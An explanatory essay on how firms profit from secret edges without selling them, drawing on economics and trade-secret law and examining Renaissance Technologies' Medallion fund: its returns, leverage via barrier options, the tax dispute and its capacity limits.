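# Firms that profited from a secret edge without selling it, and whether an AI lab could do the same

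## What are the ways to profit from an edge, and when does a firm keep it secret?

Most firms that discover something valuable sell it in some form. A drug company sells the drug, and a university with a patent sells permission to use it. A smaller group of firms keep the discovery and make money by using it themselves. The best known is Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm whose Medallion fund trades on secret methods for the benefit of its own staff. Manufacturers with secret industrial processes are an older example.

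An edge is knowledge or a method that lets one firm do something profitable that its rivals cannot yet do. Few edges last, because rivals learn, copy or find something better. The time until they catch up is the firm's lead time, and much of the economics of secrecy is about how to earn the most before it runs out.

### Five ways to earn from an edge

A firm with an edge can patent it, which means publishing the discovery in exchange for a temporary legal monopoly. It can license the method to other firms for a fee. It can use the edge to make a product and sell the product. It can sell a service that runs on the edge, so that customers get the results while the method stays on the firm's premises. Or it can keep the edge for its own use, applying it inside the firm to make money without selling, licensing or revealing it.

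The boundaries between these options are blurry. A dye works can sell cloth to anyone and keep its process secret. Firms also combine the options. The economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes how petrochemical companies license their processes to other producers but keep secret the recipe for the catalyst, the substance that makes the reaction run. Licensees promise not to analyse the catalyst. One who breaks that promise gains little, because the catalyst's important properties lie in its physical structure, and analysis does not show how to produce that structure. The licensee still has to buy the catalyst from the licensor, who can cut off the supply.

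### Why knowledge is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Kenneth Arrow, 1962) explains why selling an edge outright often fails. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he has no need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure problem. A sensible buyer who cannot look first may offer the average value of similar information, judged by past experience. That offer is fair for an ordinary secret but far too low for an extraordinary one, so owners have the most reason to withhold their best secrets.

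Even if the owner manages to sell the information, the first customer can reproduce it at little or no cost and pass it on. Arrow concluded that, without special legal protection, the original possessor can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information himself. He had reservations about this because it wastes knowledge that others could use at no extra cost, and the owner may be worse at exploiting it than they would be. Using the information himself doesn't keep it fully secret either, because productive use reveals at least part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

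Contracts reduce the disclosure problem, because a buyer can sign an enforceable confidentiality agreement before seeing the secret. The US Supreme Court gave this as one reason to uphold state trade-secret law in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). It reasoned that without a binding duty on licensees, owners would hoard their secrets or waste money building factories and sales networks that already existed elsewhere in the industry. But the Court also acknowledged that a leak through theft or breach of confidence can be hard to detect or prove. A firm that shows its edge to ten prospective buyers, each under an agreement, has ten possible sources of a leak and may never learn which one was responsible.

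Investors, like buyers, want to know what they are paying for. Arrow adds that outside money is also scarce for risky discoveries because success depends on both luck and the managers' decisions, which are hard to separate, so anyone who takes on the managers' risk also weakens their incentive to succeed. He thought the best available remedy was a large corporation running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Such a firm in effect insures itself, which a small firm with one big secret cannot do.

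### Who collects the profit

A firm that sells a product instead of its knowledge may still lose the profits to someone else. In the early 1970s the British records and electronics company EMI had the first CAT scanner, a machine that produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, and it entered the American market in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than anything hospitals were used to, and they needed training, support and servicing that EMI could not supply. Competitors could also take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment and had service organisations, did so and improved on it. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. The collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize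 for the invention.

The case is Teece's main example of a general argument he first published in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). An innovation almost never makes money without complementary assets, meaning the capital, factories, data, licences and customers that turn it into income. The innovator has time to build or rent these assets when imitation is hard, but when it is easy, many firms soon have the innovation and the profit goes to whoever holds the assets that remain scarce. An incumbent with a monopoly over such an asset could take all of the profit.

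The type of asset a firm needs to exploit a discovery matters as much as how easily rivals can copy the discovery. Many suppliers offer generic assets, such as the machinery that makes running shoes, so none can demand a large share of the profit. Specialised assets, such as a service network for scanners, take time and irreversible investment to build. A firm that has a well-protected discovery and needs only generic assets can stay small and license the discovery, as the research company Universal Oil Products did with its oil refining processes. A firm that has an easily copied discovery and needs specialised assets should try to own them, although an established rival may win before it can raise the money.

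A trading firm's complementary assets are mostly money, computers and access to brokers. These are close to generic, so no supplier has an obvious claim on the profit. The employees who know the method are in a stronger position to demand a share.

In *The Logic of Appropriability*, the economist Sidney Winter (2006) connected Teece's argument to Arrow's. An innovator who can make a product for *c* and sell it for *P* earns (*P* − *c*) × Δ*t* per unit of output, where Δ*t* is the time before rivals force the price down. Even without a patent, this lead time may repay the cost of the discovery, and secrecy lengthens it. Scale also matters, because a method that saves a dollar per unit is worth more to a firm that makes a million units than to one that makes a thousand. A large firm can therefore profit by using the method itself, where a small one would have to license it.

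A rough calculation shows that the case for keeping a method secret and using it in-house depends heavily on the firm's size and on how badly the alternatives work. Winter describes an ideal case in which an inventor with a perfect patent licenses a whole competitive industry for a royalty just below the cost saving. If a firm with a tenth of the industry's output could license such a patent for twenty years but chose secrecy instead, it would collect the saving only on its own tenth, and the secret would have to last two hundred years to bring in the same total. If rivals could design around the patent so easily that the firm collected only 5 per cent of the possible royalties, ten years of secrecy would earn as much as the patent. Secrecy may earn the firm more than this if lower costs let it take customers from rivals and it has the factories to serve them.

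An innovator can also profit from a discovery without having any customers for it. If the innovation will raise the price of some asset, the innovator can buy that asset before anyone else knows. Winter calls this the Hirshleifer case, after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and points out that the innovator's gain can exceed the total benefit of the innovation, which leaves everyone else worse off. The secret has to last only until the innovator finishes buying. Trading on private information about future prices works in much the same way, but involves no invention.

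### Trade secrets and patents

A trade secret is information that the law protects against theft for as long as it meets three tests. According to the *WIPO Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2024), published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, people in the relevant business must not generally know the information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Almost any information can qualify, including recipes, customer lists, software code and a secret combination of well-known ingredients. A record of failures can also qualify, since a rival could use it to avoid repeating them. The owner does not have to register anything, and protection has no fixed end.

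Patents cover fewer things. In the United States, a patentable invention must be a new, useful and non-obvious process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. The inventor has to describe it fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In return, the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling it until twenty years after applying. If the invention is a process, the inventor can also stop them from selling what they make with it.

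Patents and trade secrets differ most when a rival makes the same discovery honestly. A patent holder can stop the rival from using the invention, even if he thought of it alone or worked it out from the product. Trade-secret law forbids only stealing a secret or betraying a confidence, so a rival who has done neither has broken no rule. The federal definition of "improper means" in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* includes theft, bribery and espionage, and expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working out how a thing is made by studying it. If the rival then publishes what he has found, nobody can keep it as a trade secret any longer.

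*Kewanee* shows how this works in practice. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation, starting with crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. It relied on secrecy and on confidentiality agreements with its staff. Former employees were behind a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. With inside knowledge, they had matched 17 years of work in about eight months. Harshaw won an injunction covering 20 of the 40 secrets it claimed, but only because the knowledge had come from its former staff. It would have had no case if Bicron's founders had bought a crystal and reverse-engineered it.

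Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, compared patent law to a barrier and trade-secret law to a sieve, and thought it very unlikely that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy. Justice Marshall disagreed. He argued that for an inventor who means to use the invention himself, protection without a time limit can be better than a patent that expires. Marshall seems to have been right, since Harshaw had chosen secrecy for a process that Justice Douglas, in dissent, considered almost certainly patentable. James Pooley (2013), writing in *Trade Secrets* as a senior WIPO official, called secrecy the form of protection that businesses use most, although his claim covers a lot of information that no one could patent.

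Secrecy works best for processes. Patents protect them poorly, according to Teece, and a secret survives only if the firm can offer its product to the public without revealing the technology behind it. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup meets that condition, but the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving planning problems, does not. An edge is also easier to keep secret if it consists partly of tacit knowledge, the know-how in people's skills and routines that is hard to write down, because a thief cannot copy it from a file.

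A firm that keeps its edge secret risks having a rival discover it independently. The majority in *Kewanee* cited research on multiple discovery, which found that if one person had not made a discovery, another probably would have, and fairly soon. Using the secret speeds this up, because rivals who see the result know that a solution exists. One of them may patent it. Mondaq (2017), a legal news service, notes that the original user may then have to rely on a prior-use defence, which lets someone who was already using an invention continue to use it.

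### Four questions for any secret edge

Whether own use makes sense for a particular firm comes down to a few facts about the edge and the firm:

1. Can outsiders infer the edge from what the firm sells or does?
2. How much money can the edge absorb before extra money earns nothing?
3. Does the firm need outside capital?
4. How long is the lead time?

Suppose a hazelnut trading firm with $10 million of its own money has found a way to forecast the harvest six weeks before the official estimate. The official estimate moves the price by 10 per cent each year, and the firm trades before it is published. Brokers who see the firm's orders may notice that it is usually right, and perhaps copy its trades, but they can't tell from the orders how the forecast works. Selling the forecasts would reveal more, because customers could compare several years of them with weather records and work out the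 method.

The firm's own orders also move the price against it, an effect called price impact. Suppose every $10 million it trades takes one percentage point off a 10 per cent gain. Trading $10 million then earns 9 per cent, or $900,000. Trading $50 million earns 5 per cent, or $2.5 million, which is the maximum. At $100 million the profit is gone. Traders use the term "capacity" for the amount a strategy can trade before price impact uses up its profit.

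Reaching $50 million by reinvesting its profits would take the firm more than twenty harvests. If a rival will find the same method after five, the firm would earn a little over $5 million in total using only its own money. With another $40 million from investors at the start, it would earn $12.5 million before paying them. Selling the method to a chocolate maker for $8 million would therefore earn the firm more than using it with only its own money, but less than using it with outside money if the investors took less than $4.5 million. Both the chocolate maker and the investors will ask why they should believe the forecast. The firm can show them its trading results instead of its method, but each harvest spent building that record uses up a fifth of its lead time.

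## What did Renaissance's Medallion fund earn, and how?

Renaissance Technologies is the closest real counterpart to the hazelnut trader, except that it makes millions of small forecasts a year instead of one big one. It has traded on these forecasts since the 1980s without selling its method or explaining it beyond some general remarks.

### From currency trading to a single model

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University before leaving in 1978 to trade currencies. Most of what outsiders know about the following years comes from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a history of the firm by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Gregory Zuckerman. He describes how Simons and another mathematician, Leonard Baum, began with a simple currency model but soon traded mostly on their own judgement, with large gains and then large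 losses. Simons founded Renaissance in 1982 and started the Medallion fund in 1988 to trade by computer model.

Medallion did badly at first. In 1989 the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp rebuilt its trading system to hold positions for a day or two instead of a week or more. His colleague Henry Laufer argued for one model covering every market the fund traded, rather than a separate model for each. A single model could draw on all the firm's data, and Renaissance could apply it to markets with little price history.

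Stocks came last, after currencies and commodities. Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM, joined in 1993 and built a stock-trading system that kept losing money. Zuckerman writes that a younger programmer eventually traced much of the trouble to a fixed, out-of-date value for the S&P 500 share index in the code. PWL Capital (2020), a Canadian investment firm, dates Medallion's take-off to 1995, when Mercer and Brown got stock trading to work. Stocks mattered because the fund's method needed as many different things to bet on as it could find, and there are thousands of stocks but only a few dozen currencies and commodities worth trading.

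### What the fund earned

Zuckerman reported that Medallion's returns from 1988 to 2018 averaged about 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after. It never had a losing year before fees. He put its total trading profit at a little over $100 billion. Market news pages such as investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout in March* (2020) have repeated that figure.

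The difference between 66 and 39 per cent is very large because Medallion's fees are high. The fund charges 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits, among the highest rates in the industry according to Fortune's obituary of Simons (2024). On a 66 per cent gain, the charge on assets takes 5 points and the profit share takes 44 per cent of the remaining 61, or about 27 points, which leaves the investor 34 per cent. Zuckerman's average of 39 per cent is higher because Simons raised the fees in stages and early investors paid less. Since 2005 only employees have been able to invest, so the fees now mainly divide the profit between the firm's owners and the staff with money in the fund.

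Medallion earned about half of the $100 billion from 2010 to 2018. The fund stayed at about $10 billion over that period and returned more than 29 per cent after fees every year, according to the journalist Whyte (2020) in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. With fees of 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits, a 29 per cent return after fees means about 57 per cent before them, or $5.7 billion a year. Nine years at that rate come to $51 billion, and most of the actual returns were higher.

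None of these figures comes from public audited accounts, because Medallion is a private fund and does not publish its results. Renaissance declined to comment for Whyte's article. Zuckerman compiled his table from his own reporting, and other outlets give different numbers. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* gives almost 80 per cent a year before fees. For 2016, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25 per cent after fees, where Zuckerman's table has 35.6. That ten-point gap is a reason not to rely on any single year's figure. The overall picture depends less on the source, since even 25 per cent after fees of this size would mean about 50 per cent before them.

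The record of Medallion's returns since Zuckerman's book is patchy. Fortune reports that Medallion gained 76 per cent in 2020, while the funds Renaissance runs for outside investors had double-digit losses. Medallion earned 30 per cent in 2024, according to Business Insider's *Renaissance Technologies, Marshall Wace lead quant hedge fund peers* (2025). Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Tech and Two Sigma lead 2024 quant gains* gives that year's returns for the two main outside funds, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) gives 2026 figures for both of those funds but none for Medallion.

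| Year | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Diversified Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% (Zuckerman: 35.6%) | 21.5% | 10.7% | Morningstar |
| 2018 | 76% before fees | 8.5% | 3.2% | Whyte |
| 2020 | 76% | double-digit loss | double-digit loss | Fortune |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% | Business Insider, Hedgeweek |
| 2026 to July | no figure | 4.5% | 14% | News Anyway |

Some of these comparisons overstate Medallion's advantage. Its 76 per cent return for 2018 is before fees, and its investors kept about 40 per cent. That is still far more than the outside funds made, but it halves the gap. The 2024 figure is harder to interpret because the summary of the Business Insider report doesn't specify whether the 30 per cent return is before or after fees. If it is after fees, Medallion made nearly 59 per cent before them, which is an ordinary year by its own standards. If it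 is before fees, investors kept 14 per cent and would have done better in either of the outside funds.

Bloomberg's list of the best hedge funds of 2025, reported in cash.ch's *Diese Top-Hedgefonds lieferten Renditen von über 30 Prozent*, has fourteen funds that returned 29 per cent or more after fees. Medallion is not among them, perhaps only because nobody gave Bloomberg its return. Its average annual return of 39 per cent would have ranked seventh. Several funds earn that much in a good year, but Medallion is unusual because it averaged that for three decades.

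### A small edge, used very often

Renaissance outlined its method in a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2014. The firm collects public data, and its scientists build models that use the data to predict price movements. The predictions are "profitable only slightly more often than not". The firm therefore makes a very large number of trades, so that the small average gain outweighs the luck in each one, and borrows money to enlarge the result.

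According to Zuckerman's book, Mercer allegedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades, and that "you can make billions that way". The remark is second-hand and leaves out how much the fund won when it was right and lost when it was wrong, but it is good enough for a worked example.

A one-dollar, even-money bet with a 50.75 per cent chance of winning has an average gain of 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars, or 1.5 cents. A casino keeps more, an average of 2.7 cents per dollar, from bets on red at a single-zero roulette wheel. The standard deviation of the first bet, which measures how far results typically stray from the average because of luck, is almost exactly one dollar, more than sixty times the average gain.

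Over *N* independent bets, the expected gain grows in proportion to *N*, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of *N*, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The ratio of expected gain to standard deviation is therefore 0.015 × √*N*. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is $150 and the standard deviation is $100, a ratio of 1.5, so the chance of having lost money is about 7 per cent. After 100,000 bets, the expected gain is $1,500 and the standard deviation is about $316, a ratio of about 4.7, and the chance of a loss is roughly one in a million.

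Medallion traded far more often than that. Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief*, summarising the Senate subcommittee's findings, gives an average of 26 to 39 million trades in one year, many of them held for only a few seconds. The formula gives a ratio of 76 for 26 million independent bets, which would make even a losing day almost impossible. No fund has come close to that record, so the bets can't have been independent. Some trades are parts of one larger order, and others are separate decisions that all lose money when the same thing happens, such as a sudden fall in bank shares.

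Even a very small correlation between bets does a lot of damage. If every pair of bets has a correlation of *ρ*, the ratio becomes

0.015 × √*N* / √(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

and however large *N* gets, the ratio cannot rise above 0.015/√*ρ*.

| Number of bets | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.0001 | *ρ* = 0.001 | *ρ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
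| 1,000,000 | 15 | 1.49 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

If every pair of bets has a correlation of one in a hundred, which a statistician would struggle to detect between any two trades, a million bets are almost no safer than ten thousand. To reduce the risk further, a trader has to find bets that fail for different reasons, or cancel out the reasons they share. Medallion cancelled out shared reasons partly by holding thousands of positions at a time, some long, which gain if a price rises, and some short, which gain if it falls. A general rise or fall in the market then helps one side about as much as it hurts the other.

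This doesn't always work. In August 2007 several quantitative funds, which also trade by computer model, sold similar holdings at the same time. Zuckerman reports that Medallion lost about a fifth of its value within days, but recovered and finished the year with a large gain. Bets that had looked unrelated failed together because other funds had made them too.

Medallion's unbroken run of profitable years gives a rough idea of how independent its trades were. If its annual results followed a bell curve with the same ratio of expected gain to risk every year, a ratio of about 2 would give it an even chance of 31 years without a loss. At Mercer's success rate, reaching that ratio takes about 18,000 independent bets a year, so tens of millions of trades would have provided only about that much diversification. The true number of independent bets could easily be several times higher or lower,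 but it was clearly a tiny fraction of the number of trades.

An edge this small also leaves little room for trading costs. A real trade wins or loses only part of the stake. If a typical $10,000 position gains or loses 1 per cent, or $100, while the fund holds it, the example's edge of one and a half cents per dollar at risk is worth an average of $1.50. Commissions and price impact above that would make the system lose money. The finance professor Campbell Harvey, of Duke University, told Whyte he did not know how Medallion traded but surmised that its execution, meaning how cheaply it gets orders filled, must be "stellar". Medallion's reported returns before fees are already net of trading costs.

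### What leverage adds

Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, multiplies both gains and losses. It can turn a small, steady return into a large one, but it cannot improve the ratio of gain to risk. Brown, by then co-chief executive, told the Senate subcommittee that without leverage "our models produce modest returns with very low volatility". The subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested.

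Given those numbers, the underlying return could have been modest. A fund with one dollar of its own and $17 of borrowed money holds $18 of positions. If it pays 3 per cent interest, its positions have to beat that rate by only 3.5 percentage points to earn 66 per cent on its own dollar, since 3 + 18 × 3.5 = 66. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the firm may not have used that much leverage across the whole fund or in every year. With less leverage, the positions must have earned more.

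Borrowing magnifies losses as much as gains. If $18 of positions backed by $1 of the fund's own money fall by 5.6 per cent, the fund loses that dollar, and if they fall any further it owes the lender money. Only a fund with very steady returns can sensibly borrow on this scale or find a lender willing to let it.

### The barrier options

Ordinary stockbrokers could not have provided all this money. US rules on buying shares with a broker's loan generally require the customer to put up half the price, which limits leverage to 2 to 1. From about 1999 Renaissance got round the limit with barrier options, also called basket options, which it bought from Deutsche Bank and Barclays. An ordinary option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. These gave Renaissance the right to the profits on a whole account of securities, which Renaissance itself managed. With a premium of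 $100 million, an option of this kind worked as follows:

1. Renaissance paid the bank the premium of $100 million, which was 10 per cent of the account. The bank financed the other $900 million and held the whole account in its own name.
2. The bank appointed Renaissance to manage the account, and the firm's models bought and sold through it all day.
3. If the positions gained 10 per cent, the account made $100 million. After, say, 3 per cent interest on the bank's $900 million, Renaissance was due $73 million, a 73 per cent return on its premium.
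4. If the account lost nearly 10 per cent, its value hit a barrier. The option ended, the bank sold the positions, and Renaissance lost its premium but owed nothing more.
5. If the option had lasted more than a year, Renaissance exercised it, collected the profit, and reported it for tax as a long-term gain.

With a 10 per cent premium, Medallion could hold positions worth ten times the money it put up, and the arrangements allowed leverage of up to 20 to 1. They also limited Medallion's loss to the premium. If a crash had taken an account down 15 per cent before the bank could sell, the bank would have borne the last $50 million of the loss in this example. With an ordinary loan, the bank could have claimed that $50 million from the fund.

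The options also let Renaissance raise a great deal of outside money without explaining its method. A bank that owned the account could see every trade in it, but not the model that chose the trades. It didn't need to, because Renaissance's premium took the first losses and the bank could close the account at the barrier. Unlike the hazelnut trader's investors, who had to believe the forecast before they put up money, the banks only had to believe that they could sell the positions before losses reached 10 per cent. They received interest and fees, and the profit above that went to Renaissance.

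### The tax dispute

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected most to the fifth step. US law taxes profits at a lower rate if the asset was held for more than a year. Steven Rosenthal of the Tax Policy Center, whom the subcommittee had asked to assess the gains, said Congress had favoured long-term gains for almost a century and had never extended this to short-term ones. He noted that the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. The funds held an option for a year before exercising it, which let them report profits from positions held for seconds or days as though they had owned a single asset the whole time.

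In its July 2014 report, the subcommittee found that Renaissance had made about $34 billion of trading profit through these options from 1999 to 2013, and estimated that the tax treatment had saved its investors about $6.8 billion. That saving is a fifth of the profit, which fits a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two tax rates for most of the period. The subcommittee argued that Renaissance in substance owned the securities and had borrowed money to buy them, because it chose every trade and took nearly all the profit.

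Renaissance replied that the tax treatment was correct under the law at the time. It said it wanted the options for their leverage and their protection against a catastrophic loss, both of which were valuable however long an option lasted. This plausibly explains why the firm bought barrier options, but not why they had to last more than a year, since the leverage and loss protection would have worked just as well in a six-month option.

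The dispute with the tax authorities ended in September 2021, when Renaissance told its investors that current and former insiders would settle. Press reports put the settlement at about $7 billion in tax, interest and penalties for 2005 to 2015. Simons agreed to pay a further $670 million himself. By settling, the firm avoided the risk of a worse result in court, and no court ruled on the legal question.

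The affair helps confirm Medallion's returns but doesn't explain them, because they are all measured before the investors' own taxes. The subcommittee worked from the records of the firm and its banks, so its figure of $34 billion is the closest thing to an outside check on Medallion's profits. That figure covers only fifteen years of trading through the options, so it is consistent with Zuckerman's much larger total.

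### Cornell's puzzle and the answers to it

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so nobody should beat the market year after year except by luck or by taking more risk. Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at UCLA, examined Zuckerman's figures for Medallion in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019) and found "no adequate rational market explanation for this performance".

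Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988, with all gains reinvested and no fees, would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018. The same $100 in the US stock market would have grown to $1,910. He also calculated that an investor with perfect foresight, who held shares in every month when they beat Treasury bills and held the bills in every other month, would have ended up with $331,288. The market grew by about 10 per cent a year, the perfect forecaster's money by 30 per cent, and Medallion by 63 per cent.

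He then tested whether the fund had earned its returns by taking risks that markets are known to reward, such as the general risk of owning shares. According to PWL Capital's account of the paper, the fund's exposure to these risks was negative. So if anything, Medallion should have earned less than the market.

No one could have turned $100 into $400 million this way, because the fund paid out its profits and stayed at about $10 billion. At the same rate, a million dollars would have become almost $4 trillion. After fees, the return was 39 per cent a year, which would have turned $100 into $2.7 million at most. The perfect forecaster is also a weaker benchmark than he seems, because he never borrows. With Medallion's leverage, he would have earned far more than the fund.

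Zuckerman's own response was mainly about leverage. He told Whyte that the returns were "less perplexing to me, though no less remarkable", and that people had overlooked how much cheap borrowing contributed. Consistent returns let a fund borrow cheaply, he said, and Medallion got those from better data, better people and a willingness to limit its size. This explains why the returns were so large, but not how the fund achieved such consistent returns.

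A hedge fund consultant who had reviewed the paper thought Cornell was comparing Medallion with the wrong things. The consultant saw it as a technology business that needs only a little capital, like Hudson River Trading, whose computers accounted for about 5 per cent of US stock trading in 2014. A good software company may earn 60 per cent a year on its capital without anyone thinking this challenges economic theory, because the return pays for work and ideas, and the business uses little capital. On this view, the figure to explain is Medallion's profit in dollars, about $7.6 billion in 2018. That is a huge amount for a firm of about 300 people, but small compared with the trillions of dollars of securities traded every year.

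This seems the strongest answer, and it fits how the fund worked. At 30 million trades a year, a $7 billion profit would come to about $230 a trade. A price can be so nearly right that almost nobody would find it worth correcting, but a firm that can correct millions of such prices cheaply may still get rich. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that markets must leave some profit of this kind, since otherwise nobody would pay to gather the information that keeps prices accurate. Their argument doesn't explain why one firm should collect so much of it for so long. Kenneth French, a Dartmouth College professor known for his work on efficient markets, told Whyte only that Renaissance's people seemed to be "just better than the rest of us".

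Luck and fraud are both poor explanations for Medallion's returns. A fund that makes money in three years out of four has about one chance in 7,500 of making money 31 years in a row. Many thousands of funds have existed, so one might well do that by chance, but not while averaging 66 per cent a year. A fund that invents its profits needs a steady supply of new investors' money to pay the old ones, but Medallion stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and later returned its outside investors' money. Its insiders would also hardly have agreed to pay billions of dollars in tax on profits they had invented.

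*The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend* (Calvello, 2020) argues that Cornell was puzzled only because he assumed that human reason must be able to explain investment results. Calvello pointed to AI systems that learn for themselves and can reach results beyond human knowledge, and suggested that investing might work in the same way. He gave no evidence that Medallion used such systems, and the firm describes its own work as scientists building models from data. But Zuckerman gives him some support, reporting that by 1997 the researchers could not fully explain more than half of the patterns they were finding, and that they traded on such patterns if the statistics were strong enough. Even Medallion's own staff may therefore not know the economic reason behind its trades.

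In *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (Whyte, 2020), Cornell also called the gap of 17 to 19 percentage points between Medallion and the firm's other funds "really surprising". If Renaissance's people were simply better than everyone else, all their funds should do unusually well. But the outside funds follow different strategies, and one of them, the Institutional Equities Fund, is also bigger than Medallion. It managed nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020, though Institutional Investor's *Renaissance suffers huge losses October* puts it at just under $20 billion more recently. The same article puts Diversified Alpha at only about $2.8 billion, so size can't be the whole explanation. The article also quotes the firm's warning that some of the two funds' positions "can be difficult to exit quickly without affecting their prices". So the edge appears to come from a particular kind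 of trading rather than from the firm in general.

In January 2020, Harvey said it was "just a matter of time" before others worked out Medallion's algorithms and competed the profits away, because machine learning, large data sets and cheap trading were available to everyone. The 76 per cent return reported for that year suggests that they had not yet done so, but the 30 per cent reported for 2024 leaves it unclear whether they have since. Harvey credited the fund's long run of profits partly to staff who stayed and kept the secrets, and partly to the firm's discipline "in not taking on too much money".

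## Why did Renaissance keep Medallion small and closed?

Investors would have given Medallion far more money than it took, but Renaissance turned most of them away because it believed a larger fund would earn a lower return. Research on how orders move prices largely supports that belief and also explains why a firm with a trading edge loses money by sharing it.

### From open fund to staff fund

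Accounts agree that Renaissance stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in 1993, but they differ on when it returned the money outsiders already had in the fund. Oster and Burton (2024), in *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*, and BloombergQuint give 2005, while Morningstar gives 2006. Both dates probably describe the same event. Institutional Investor's *Medallion to become a close knit fund*, published at the time, reported that the firm had asked its staff to buy the outsiders out, and that from 2006 only employees, former employees and their families could invest. A few exceptions remained. Teitelbaum (2007), in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, wrote that Renaissance had returned "pretty much the last" of the outside capital, and BloombergQuint later mentioned a few investors with deep connections to the firm.

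Medallion held $5.4 billion at the end of 2005, according to Institutional Investor, and about $6 billion in July 2007, according to Teitelbaum. By 2016 Renaissance was capping it at $9 billion to $10 billion. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a review of Zuckerman's book, says it never held more than $10 billion. Morningstar's figure of $3.5 billion for 2017 is hard to believe, because the fund would have needed to return well over 150 per cent before fees to make the profits Zuckerman reports for those years.

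Renaissance held the fund at this size by paying out nearly all its profits, every six months according to BloombergQuint. If it had kept them, $10 billion growing at 29 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018 would have become almost $100 billion. The staff had to invest their payouts elsewhere, where, as Morningstar pointed out, returns were likely to be much worse.

Mark Silber, the firm's chief financial officer, said in 2005 that the aim was to contain the fund's size to protect its returns. Institutional Investor doubted that a $5.4 billion fund was being contained. But the relevant measure of size is how much a fund trades, and Medallion traded many times its capital each year. It turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, and BloombergQuint reports that its share-trading group used leverage of four to five times its capital. With leverage of four and a half times and thirty turnovers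 a year, a fund with $5.4 billion of capital would buy more than $700 billion of securities a year.

The staff also had a simpler reason to remove the outsiders. Once a fund is full, every outside dollar takes the place of an employee's dollar. At Medallion's average return, an outsider kept about 34 cents of profit a year on each dollar after the fund's later fees. The staff could collect that profit themselves once they had enough money to fill the fund, and after more than a decade of such returns they apparently had enough. Their growing wealth therefore explains why the outsiders had to leave when they did, although the cap itself came from the concern about size.

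### How much money a trade can absorb

In the hazelnut example price impact was linear, so an order twice as large moved the price twice as far. In real markets, impact seems to grow with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

The order in question is what researchers call a metaorder, a large order that a trader splits into many small ones and feeds to the market over hours or days. Let *Q* be its size in dollars, *V* the value of all trading in that share in a day, and *s* the share's daily volatility, which is the typical size of its price move in one day. The square-root law puts the impact at

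*c* · *s* · √(*Q*/*V*)

where *c* is a constant, usually not far from 1. If the trader's forecast is worth an average gain of *a* per dollar before impact, the expected profit is

*aQ* − *c* · *s* · √(*Q*/*V*) · *Q*

The gain grows in proportion to *Q*, but the cost grows with *Q* to the power of 1.5 and eventually overtakes it. Profit is highest where one more dollar adds as much to the cost as to the gain, which is where *a* = 1.5 · *c* · *s* · √(*Q*/*V*). Solving for *Q* gives the best size:

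*Q*\* = *V* · (2*a*/3*cs*)²

At that size impact takes two thirds of the gain, so the profit is *aQ*\*/3.

Suppose the forecast is worth 0.1 per cent, the share moves 2 per cent on a typical day, *c* is 1, and investors trade $500 million of the share each day. The most profitable order is then about $556,000, or about 0.11 per cent of the day's trading, and it earns $185.

| Order size | Gain before impact | Impact cost | Profit |
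|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $28 | $72 |
| $556,000 | $556 | $370 | $185 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $894 | $106 |
| $1,250,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | $2,000 | $2,530 | −$530 |

A trader with $2 million to invest would do better to leave most of it in the bank. Borrowing doesn't raise the best size to trade, because the market reacts to the size of the order, regardless of whose money pays for it. But it does let a fund reach that size with less of its own money, which is another reason Medallion could manage without outside investors.

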